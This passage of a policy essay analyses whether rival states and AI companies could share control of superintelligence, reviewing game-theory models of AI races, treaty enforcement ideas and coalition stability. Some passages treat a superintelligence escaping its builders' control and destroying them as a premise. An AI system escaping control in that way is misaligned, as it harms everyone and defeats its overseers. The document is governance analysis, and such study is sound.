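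Great wealth makes a smaller share attractive, but it could also make a deal harder to reach. Bostrom and colleagues expect that a small fraction of that wealth would nearly satisfy many wants with diminishing returns. Once those are satisfied, people may turn to wants that have no limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes this point about moral disagreements over the resources of space, where people who want as much as possible of different things have little to trade. A bargain made now, while the parties still have ordinary wants, could therefore satisfy the parties more easily than one made after they are rich.

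### When both sides expect to win

So far we have assumed that both sides agree on the odds. If each expects to win, there may be no split that both would accept, but because they dislike the gamble, they can still agree when they are only somewhat overoptimistic. With square-root preferences, two equally hopeful sides can agree as long as neither puts its chance of winning above about 71 percent. At 75 percent, each would demand at least 56 percent of the total, and together those demands exceed the whole. Forethought's more cautious rivals could still agree at up to 92 percent.

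*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump's statement, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", as an example of the American belief that a race is under way. If Chris McGuire is right that China believes it can catch up, the two governments may already disagree about who is likely to win. But public confidence is weak evidence of private belief, because a government that hopes to bargain has good reason to sound sure it will win.

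There is better evidence on how security officials judge odds in general. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made over 60,000 estimates of whether statements about international affairs were true. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance, it was true 58 percent of the time. They also believed false statements more often than they rejected true ones. The study suggests that this tendency may help explain wars in which both sides overestimate their chances, because each side considers the statement "we will win" and is too ready to believe it.

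An error of that size would matter a great deal in the square-root example. A side that puts its chance of winning at 90 percent would hold out for 81 percent of the total, while one that puts it at 58 percent would settle for 34 percent. But the surveys measured quick intuitions, mostly about current facts, and included no Chinese officials. Governments also have analysts who work more slowly, and an earlier study found that Canadian intelligence forecasts were too cautious. Overconfidence is still a serious obstacle to a deal, though its size in a real negotiation is unknown. It may be partly correctable, since two minutes of training significantly reduced it.

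### Whether better forecasts would help

A forecast can make a deal possible by bringing rivals' estimates of their chances together. If the rivals who each claimed a 75 percent chance both came to accept odds of 60 to 40, they would have a range of 48 points to bargain over, where before they had none. But if the forecast led them to accept odds of 99 to 1, the range would be only 2 points.

Forethought shows that when rivals already agree on the odds, news about who is ahead shrinks the room for a deal on average. In the square-root example, the range is 50 points at even odds. If next month's news will move the odds to 80 to 20 in favour of either side, the range will fall to 32. If the odds start at 80 to 20, and the news is equally likely to bring them to 60 to 40 or to make the leader certain of victory, the range will either widen to 48 points or fall to zero. Waiting for the news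 therefore reduces the range from 32 points to an average of 24, even though the news might help the follower. The result is general as long as both sides see the same evidence and neither can predict which way its own estimate will move.

In Forethought's model, the leader, rather than the follower, has reason to delay a deal. If the two sides will divide the gains from a deal by a fixed rule, waiting improves the leader's alternative to a deal more than the follower's, while the gains shrink. The follower can overcome this by offering the leader a larger share of the gains available now, so in theory both should still prefer to settle at once.

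Leaders have to take superintelligence seriously before they will bargain over it. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), collaboration is best begun early, while nobody knows who will benefit more, but few people think the project is important at that stage. Bostrom suggested using this early period to promote a general principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. By the time governments care enough to negotiate over shares, they may know more about who will benefit, which would make agreement harder.

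A forecast would help a deal if it showed both sides how little they know about who will win, but it would destroy the deal if it identified the winner. Inspectors who checked each side's chips and unreleased models before a deal could likewise correct false confidence, but they might also reveal that one side was about to win. Rivals who agreed on the odds would therefore do better to settle each side's share of control first and open their laboratories to inspectors afterwards.

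### Dividing the prize and binding the winner

Money, computing power and territory are easy to divide, but control of a single superintelligence may not be, and two rivals cannot both be first. Some stakes also can't be settled with money. Tomasik notes that people often become less willing to compromise on something they hold sacred when someone offers them money for it, though they may give it up in return for something else they hold sacred.

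In a comment on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum post that summarises Forethought's paper, OscarD suggested that the United States and China build one superintelligence together instead of dividing the future between them. They would train it on Western and Chinese texts and let it reflect on what is good. Each government presumably believes that honest reflection would vindicate its own system, so each could expect to be pleased with the result. That confidence would make this deal easier, although it ruins a negotiation over shares. But both governments would have to accept the superintelligence's conclusions even if they were disappointed by them. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, replied that governments able to cooperate this closely should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to do it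 safely.

Any agreed division still faces the commitment problem. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and promises to give the other side half if it wins. In the square-root example, a side that intends to keep its promise does better than it would by racing only if it sees at least a 41 percent chance that its rival would do the same. With Forethought's preferences, an 8 percent chance is enough.

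MacAskill and Moorhouse's deal promises benefits but leaves each country in charge of its own AI, so it does not yet share control. It might lead to shared control because the promise is weak. A country that doubts it will be paid later has a reason to ask for a say in how its rival builds and uses the technology now, while it can still refuse to cooperate. The same weakness gives the leader a motive to offer money and keep control.

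MacAskill and Moorhouse's hope that AI could enforce treaties rests on two ideas: countries could verifiably build a treaty into their automated armies, or have independent "treaty bots" police it. Forethought goes into more detail:

- Both sides could grow in step and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and no single violation is decisive, and a country might build the key technologies in secret.
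- The deal could cover only the next 20 years or so, with a promise to renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years. But the side that was stronger by then would get better terms, and both might race to be that side.
- Each could install AI systems that would damage its own country if it broke the deal. Its rival would then need to verify that those systems really worked as described.
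- They could jointly build an impartial military force under AI control. Unlike Genoa's weak podestà, this force would have to be strong enough to deter a superpower, and everything would depend on nobody being able to capture or corrupt it.

These ideas are still sketches. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the idea in one paragraph, and Forethought lists conditions and weaknesses but offers no design that anyone could build or test. Forethought is "fairly unsure" that such a deal is possible, though more hopeful than not, and acknowledges that leaders may find the most promising methods too strange to rely on. The same tools could also do harm. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes how groups that can make binding commitments could commit to carrying out terrible threats unless others paid them.

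## Whether evenly matched rivals race or hold back

Rivals who cannot agree on how to divide the prize must still decide how carefully to build the technology. Researchers have studied this decision with game theory, in which each side makes the choice that serves it best given what it expects the other to do. A pair of choices is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. In some of these models, evenly matched rivals take the greatest risks, while in others they can hold back as easily as race. The results differ mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about how much a small lead is worth and how much worse a disaster would be than losing.

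### Cutting corners to win

Most later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

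In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on what they call enmity. At enmity 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with enmity 1 know each other's capability. With a lead of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, because the follower could then catch up only by taking no precautions. With a lead of 1, the leader can be completely safe. With no lead, neither team takes any precautions and a disaster is certain. Lower enmity lets a leader be more careful with the same lead, but two equally capable teams still take no precautions unless enmity is zero.

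The chance of a disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table shows this chance as a percentage, calculated from the paper's formulas, for teams with enmity 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. On this scale, dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0 | 60 |
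| Only its own capability | 33 | 67 |
| Everyone's capability | 42 | 67 |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only make its victory more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut corners, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader cuts corners when the runner-up is close behind.

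Extra teams add to the danger because they make a close runner-up more likely. They also lower each team's chance of winning, so a team that knows nothing about capabilities has less reason to worry about winning with an unsafe system. The exception is when skill matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, the risk then falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because the best of five is less likely to be weak.

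Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would leave fewer competitors and less enmity between them. This is a good reason for rivals to share control, but the model doesn't test whether they would, because teams in it can't choose to merge.

### When a small lead decides little

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. If one state's score exceeds its rival's by *d*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where e is about 2.718 and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 62 percent when it is 5 and 73 percent when it is 10.

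Allowing for luck greatly changes the result for equals. Under the payoffs that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, two completely hostile states that are equally capable, and know it, each choose a safety level of 2/*m*, where *m* is decisiveness, or total safety if *m* is 2 or less. The risk of disaster is then zero at a decisiveness of 2, 60 percent at 5 and 80 percent at 10. (These figures follow from the paper's payoff function, but the paper does not report them.) The certain disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which luck plays no part.

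Parity is therefore most dangerous when both sides think a little extra speed will decide who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily to build one quickly and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows the same course, evenly matched developers would become more reckless as they came to think they knew the steps to superintelligence.

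Decisiveness also determines whether rivals should want to know each other's strength. In the paper's main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above it. When strengths are public, rivals who are far apart can stop competing, but close rivals learn that a sprint might work. The paper's historical cases include the first satellites. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months.

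Another of their cases fits less well. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the build-up to poor information. But the Americans kept building after they learned, by 1961, that they had 40 missiles and the Soviets only 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000.

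In some models, whether parity is more dangerous than a wide gap depends on how hostile the rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise finds that a moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. So China's catching up with the United States could make matters worse if the two were mild rivals, but if they were bitter enemies, the greater danger might come from leaving one of them far behind.

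### A dilemma or a problem of trust

People who think a race is unavoidable often argue that if we don't build superintelligence, someone worse will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Promises are of little use because each side would break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

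Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma instead. Each state would prefer that both hold back, and will race only if it expects the other to. They start from two beliefs that advocates of a race already hold: the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and act to survive. If both beliefs are right, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, it would give a few people within that state more power than a liberal democracy could probably withstand.

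Their argument has an exception. A state could race without much risk of provoking an attack if its rivals thought they might win, which is plausible only if the race is close. Rough equality may therefore make war less likely while giving both sides a reason to keep racing.

The trust dilemma also depends on what leaders want. Katzke and Futerman say they assume, for the sake of argument, that states put security first. A government that wants dominance for its own sake might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and reassurance would not change its mind. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That seems doubtful, since the leading developers sell versions of their most capable models to ordinary businesses.

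The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that two equal countries could have reason either to race or to hold back. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 to each country and coming second is worth 20. If both develop it at the normal pace, each has an even chance of being first and expects 60. A country that accelerates alone has a 70 percent chance of being first and expects 76, minus the expected harm from the added danger, which falls on both countries.

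If that cost is 10, accelerating alone is worth 66. Both countries therefore accelerate, and each ends up with 50 when it could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 30, accelerating alone is worth only 46, so a country that trusts its rival to keep to the normal pace will do the same. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it does better to accelerate too, because it gets 30 instead of 14. This is a coordination game, in which both the slow and the fast outcomes are stable.

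In general, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. Here *A* and *B* are the values of coming first and second, *c* is the cost of the danger, and *x* is the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates. In the example, they face the dilemma if *c* is below 16. The countries are identical in every case, so parity can't determine whether they can cooperate.

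In this model, a country always accelerates if its rival does, however dangerous AGI becomes. This follows from the assumption that one reckless country already exposes both to the full danger, so a second adds none. In reality, two careless programmes would probably be more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing the assumption could change the result, since a country might then hold back even while its rival raced.

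In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose each round until AGI arrives and earn something from ordinary progress in the meantime. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the normal pace is stable as long as a country earns at least 0.7 more per round from ordinary progress at that pace than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore easier while AGI seems far away. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates, but this works only if they can detect cheating.

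### When both sides would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider the size of the gap between rivals together with the fear of disaster in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The appendix gives every formula, so readers can check what follows from the assumptions.

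Each of two states chooses to race or to pause. Racing brings a 15 percent risk of disaster if that state wins, and pausing brings none. Four quantities determine which choice is better:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and other resources. At zero, the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
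- The cost of lost control, *C*, is how bad a disaster would be. A safe victory is worth 1. When *W* is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −*C*.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how often the weaker side wins.

Armstrong and colleagues never let a disaster be worse than total defeat for completely hostile rivals. Roussel and colleagues do, since everyone might die in a disaster, and this makes room for restraint even between enemies. They find four possible situations:

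- In "Safe Harmony", both states pause whatever they expect of each other.
- In "Preemption", a mutual race is the only stable outcome.
- In "Trust", a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the follower races to overtake it.

To find out which situation applies, let *q* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. Let *B* be 0.15 divided by *σ*, which measures how much a racer gains on a rival that pauses. A state that expects its rival to pause will also pause if *C* is at least

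(*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

If it expects its rival to race, it will pause only if *C* is at least

(0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

In the most hostile case, *W* is 1. With *σ* set at 0.1, the two thresholds are 5.18*q* − 1 and 19.73*q* − 1. For equals, *q* is one half, so the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. For a leader with a gap of 0.2, *q* is 12 percent, and for its follower it is 88 percent. The table shows which outcomes are stable at each value of *C*. It is calculated from the paper's formulas, and Roussel and colleagues do not report these figures.

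| Capability gap | Only a mutual race | Either a mutual race or a mutual pause | Leader pauses, follower races | Only a mutual pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | never | 1.35 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |
| 0.3 | never | never | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause at a lower level of harm from losing control than unequal rivals can, but they can also remain stuck in a race at a much higher level. When that level is between 1.6 and 8.9, whether they pause or race depends on trust.

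Suppose *C* is 4. Two equal states then each expect a payoff of 0.5 if both pause and −0.18 if both race. A state that races while its rival pauses gets only 0.20, so a state that expects its rival to pause has no reason to race. But a state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.31, so it will race if it expects its rival to. With a gap of 0.2 between the states and the same fear of disaster, neither has to trust the other, because the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then does slightly better by pausing too.

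Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption, in which racing is the only stable outcome, dominates near parity because the temptation to sprint is greatest there. Their formulas support this only in part. At exact parity, a race is the only stable outcome up to a *C* of 1.6. That limit rises to about 3.1 with a gap of 0.13, then falls, and by a gap of 0.3 a mutual race is never stable. A slight lead is therefore worse than exact parity on this measure, because the follower will probably lose if both pause and so has less to protect by being careful. At exact parity, a mutual pause is also possible over most of the range where a mutual race can last.

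Restraint is easier when luck plays a larger part. If *σ* is 0.2, equals can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches 0.8, and a mutual race is no longer stable when *C* is above 2.2. A smaller winner's advantage also makes restraint easier. With *W* at 0.7 and *σ* back at 0.1, equals can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches 0.8, and a mutual race is no longer stable when *C* is above 5.9.

Leaders act on what they believe the cost to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit and the government safety institutes that followed. These are signs of greater concern, but governments may have raised their estimate of the value of winning by just as much, and only the ratio between the two matters in the model. Leaders can also disagree about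 the danger. If one of two evenly matched rivals puts *C* at 10 and the other puts it at 1, the first pauses and the second races.

### How far to trust the numbers

The 15 percent risk comes from surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent, but Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. These surveys measure the overall danger from advanced AI, while the model's figure should cover only the extra danger from racing rather than proceeding carefully. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the risk, which no survey supports.

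The assumed risk matters because a state that takes more risk also goes faster in this model. With *W* at 1, *σ* at 0.1 and a 5 percent risk, the range in which evenly matched rivals might either race or pause runs from 2.9 to 5.2. With a 30 percent risk, it runs from 0.6 to 21. Trust matters in each case, but the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 depend too much on the assumed risk to be a sound basis for planning.

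Another problem is that Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, because the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent. *σ* therefore measures luck, and is equivalent to 1/*m* in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. A *σ* of 0.1 describes a race with a decisiveness of 10, in which small leads matter a lot. If superintelligence may never arrive, the reward for racing is smaller than these figures imply.

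Most of these models also treat each country as a single decision-maker. An American president faces elections every four years and depends on companies that compete with one another, so a choice that is best for the country over twenty years may not be best for the people making it. Two-player models leave out the coalitions that could form if there were a third power.

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, each side chooses only once and capabilities stay fixed. Real rivals can watch each other, change course and respond to accidents. Abraham and colleagues have two countries choose repeatedly, but keep them equal and the chance of AGI the same in every round. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation. None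 of these models includes the possibility that a small lead grows because the leader's AI speeds up its research.

### What rivals do after they hold back

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model something closer to a deal between rivals. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous kind of technology. When the rewards for winning are high, this prevents a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The follower has to be close enough to worry the leader. The knowledge it receives keeps it close, so it can threaten to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Cash would not give the follower this leverage, because the leader could stop paying once it was far enough ahead. Even when the deal works, the leader shares only knowledge and keeps sole control of the most capable AI.

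The outcomes in the other models are even further from shared control. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause is a slower and safer contest that one state still wins. If two evenly matched states pause, each has a 50 percent chance of being dominated by the other. With a gap of 0.2, the follower's chance of being dominated is 88 percent, yet in the model pausing is still in its own interest.

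The danger of losing control of AI gives rivals a reason to slow down, but if slowing down works, that danger is no longer a reason to share control. Two states that had agreed to pause could still divide future power between them to avoid gambling on who would win it. They would have that motive even if superintelligence were perfectly safe.

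## What changes when there are more than two parties

Two states that agree to pause need to watch only each other. A third state can side with one of them against the other, or keep building while both hold back. This makes an agreement harder to keep, but a third party can also protect the weaker of two rivals from the stronger.

The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out in 2008 how a ruling group can hold together when none of its members can make a binding promise. They had in mind military juntas and similar regimes, where nothing stops some members from getting rid of the others. The simplest version of their model makes these assumptions:

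- Each member has a fixed amount of power, and everyone knows how much.
- Members who together have more than half of the group's power can expel the rest at practically no cost.
- Expelled members get nothing and never return.
- Those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each would rather have fewer and weaker partners.

Members also think ahead. Nobody helps to expel a partner if it expects to be next.

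### Why three can hold together when four cannot

Suppose there are four possible members, with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 6. It helps to start with smaller groups.

1. Two members cannot hold together. If their powers are 3 and 4, the stronger has more than half of the total and expels the weaker.
2. Three can. If their powers are 3, 4 and 5, any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be alone with a stronger partner and would lose everything. It therefore refuses to help.
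3. Four cannot. The members with 3, 4 and 5 have 12 of the total of 18, and they know that the three of them can hold together. They can safely expel the member with 6, and the weakest of them raises its share of the spoils from 17 to 25 percent.

The strongest member is the one to go, because the others would get less if they kept it and expelled someone weaker.

Groups of five or six nearly equal members also shrink to three. A group of seven is stable because three members are no longer a majority, and any larger faction that took over would itself shrink to three. The members who would then be pushed out refuse to join the takeover. The next stable size is 15, and each later one is twice the previous size plus one.

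The economist Gordon Tullock argued that plotting would tend to reduce a junta to a single man. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the process can stop at three because the members distrust one another. By the same logic, three AI powers could share control without goodwill or enforceable treaties. Two exactly equal powers could also share control, because neither would have a majority, but the slightest difference between them would end the arrangement.

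A small gain in power can also reverse a leader's position. The members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them, so they would expel a fourth member with 11, but a fourth member with 13 would expel them. A leader just short of dominance therefore has good reason to hurry or to hide its strength, and the others have good reason to act early.

### How AI powers differ from a junta

The assumption that power is fixed is the least realistic one for AI. Suppose the member whose power is 5 in the group of three is about to reach 8. The other two have only 7 between them, so it will soon be able to expel them both. They could expel it now, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker. Without a binding promise, the weakest member loses everything either way. A developer whose models speed up its own research could upset a balance among three in this way.

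Expelling a state would also harm the remaining members. A group of AI powers could shut a country out of a joint project or stop selling it chips, but the country would keep its territory and army and could go on building. Suppose the spoils are worth 100 and each remaining member loses 9 when anyone is expelled. In the group of four, no majority would then gain from an expulsion, so all four would stay. The losses from excluding a major state may therefore help a large group stay together, but they also make the group's threats against a cheat less believable.

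A bare majority of AI power may not be enough to overpower the rest. If a faction needed more than two-thirds, the stable sizes would be 1, 2, 4 and 7. Two nearly equal members could then share control, but a group of three would lose its weakest. For example, if the members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, the two stronger ones have 9 of the 12 and can remove the third. The one with 4 is safe afterwards because its partner has only 5 of the remaining 9. Under either threshold, a group lasts if the factions able to seize control could not themselves survive. But the stable sizes depend on the threshold, so it doesn't follow that the world needs exactly three AI powers.

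The model also starts with a group that already rules together. AI powers build their systems separately, so they would first have to decide to put anything under common control, and the model leaves out that decision.

### Outsiders, inspectors and cheats

A pause can last only until the nearest outsider catches up. If two leaders stop and a third developer is nine months behind, it could catch up in nine months. It might take longer, since followers learn a good deal from what leaders release and would have less to learn from during a pause. The leaders could extend the pause by bringing the third developer into the agreement, but only until the next outsider caught up, and the group would have one more member to check for compliance.

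If every member inspects every other, two members need two sets of inspections, five need 20 and ten need 90. A shared inspectorate would need only one set per member. The chance that at least one member cheats still rises as the group grows. If each member independently has a 95 percent chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all of them do is 90 percent with two members, 77 percent with five and 60 percent with ten.

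Punishing a cheat is also harder in a larger group. One of two rivals can threaten to resume the race if the other cheats, but in a group of ten, resuming the race would also hurt the members that complied. The group would do better to punish only the cheat, for instance by cutting off its chips, and this works best when the other members lose little by excluding one. That condition would therefore make a group of ten easier to police, although it makes a group of four unstable in the coalition model.

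Countries outside the leading pair can also make the leaders more suspicious. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains why a government preparing for a war with AI weapons would restrict what it sells to third countries, which might pass chips to its rival or be easier to spy on. But some outsiders could be useful. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that because AI systems are so hard to inspect, influence moves to whoever controls audits and certification, and that "swing states" between the United States and China can gain from this. Such a country might do part of the job of Genoa's podestà by telling each side what the other was doing, though it would lack the soldiers to tip the balance against a side that cheated.

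### When the parties are companies inside states

Suppose the parties with powers of 3, 4 and 5 are companies in one country, and the party with 6 is another country's national programme. All four are roughly equal. But if the first country's government can make its companies work together, it has 12 against 6, and there is no balance between the countries. The United States is in something like this position. No coalition of other states could match its share of the world's AI chips, but many of those chips belong to companies that compete with one another.

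Governments can license developers, seize them or force them to merge. States keep "formidable powers" over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance. 360info reports that China's government used such powers to force the technology company Alibaba to cancel the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group, and later to order Ant to give up all its financial business except electronic payments.

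The American government would find it harder to discipline AI companies because it depends on them. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) describes a loop in which privatisation makes the federal government increasingly reliant on large technology companies for computing and digital infrastructure. A government may also not want to restrain its companies. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that states have an incentive to remove whatever holds back companies that add to national power.

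Companies can also influence how their government sees its rival. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives several American examples. In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later decided that the warning was a sales pitch. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. In its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

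Transformer contrasts this with Chinese policy. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. However, China's latest five-year plan does promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing now, American talk of a race might persuade it to start.

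These examples show that companies used the fear of China to ask for what they wanted. The examples are weaker evidence that the companies caused American policy, since officials had their own reasons to worry after China announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Some of the executives probably believed what they were saying. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supported organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

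### Whether rivalry among companies helps countries bargain

A government with several leading developers has some advantages in a negotiation. If one company refuses to cooperate, the government can turn to another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that the US military had made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which may have made its later clash with Anthropic easier to withstand. Close competition can also make companies more willing to accept a limit, because a developer that wants to slow down but fears its domestic rivals loses little from a rule that binds them all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. If that is right, a licensing rule in the United States alone would remove much of the competitive pressure.

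But the companies want different things from their government. At an event in September 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed with controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad (Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports both). The Biden administration's policy was close to Anthropic's. Under Trump, the government moved towards the position of chipmakers such as Nvidia and planned to take 15 percent of the revenue from some sales to China.

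A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder whether an American promise would outlast the influence of the companies that favoured it. US states add to the uncertainty. CERRE (2026) describes an unresolved conflict between federal policy, which prioritises competition with China, and laws in California and New York that are closer to the Biden administration's approach.

American and Chinese companies might also be unable to act together even when they want the same thing. *GPS-Bench* (2026) includes a simulation in which language models played 13 governments, companies and other groups affected by the American chip controls of 2022. The simulated chipmakers and AI developers on both sides wanted to adjust the controls, while political actors wanted to expand them. When the models could commit to joint projects, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese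 actors. This is weak evidence about real companies, because the researchers gave each model a record of its actor's past behavior, and the models may have just repeated the divisions of 2022.

Existing cooperation on AI between the United States and China is mostly academic. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, including on AI safety, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). This work helps each side understand the other's methods, but the researchers cannot commit a company or a government to anything.

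Rivalry among companies seems to help countries reach a bargain only if each government is able and willing to bind all of its companies. Otherwise, the other country has to worry about several developers whose compliance nobody in the negotiation can guarantee. Merging the American companies into a single project would make them easier to bind to an agreement, but the project would be far stronger than any foreign rival and so would have less need of a deal.

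### Whether the world is safer with more AI powers

People who favour many AI powers are mainly worried about domination. If several states and companies can build capable systems, a would-be dictator has to defeat or win over more opponents, and smaller countries have a choice of suppliers. That choice matters to countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan, which CERRE points out face concentrated private power, largely in foreign hands. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) argues that a growing network of forums, where countries work on shared problems without demanding identical rules, is more resilient than talk of a two-country race suggests. But these forums mostly deal with how countries use AI, so they could succeed without giving anybody a say over what the leading developers build.

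The opposing worry is that each additional power joins the race and could itself cause a disaster. In most models of races, danger rises with the number of teams. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) expects a wider range of suppliers to reduce dependence on a few countries and companies, but warns that states might build incompatible national systems in the name of security. Inspectors would then have to learn a different system in each country.

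Much of this disagreement depends on whether a single failure could cause a global disaster. Suppose five projects each have an independent 20 percent chance of losing control of their AI. The chance that at least one fails is 67 percent, compared with 20 percent if there is only one project, but the chance that all five fail is only 0.03 percent. Having five projects is therefore much worse if a single escaped system could cause a global disaster, but much better if the systems still under control could contain it. In practice, the failures would not be independent, because developers use similar methods and copy one another's. A shared flaw could cause all five to fail at once, so having several projects would provide less protection than this calculation suggests.

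Parties can have a say in how AI is built without building it themselves. A group of states could in principle avoid the danger of many developers racing each other, and still protect its members against domination, by letting one project build under rules that all of them had to approve. That protection depends on several members being strong enough to refuse. Members that did not build would need some other source of strength, such as control over chips or energy, or their approval would soon stop mattering.

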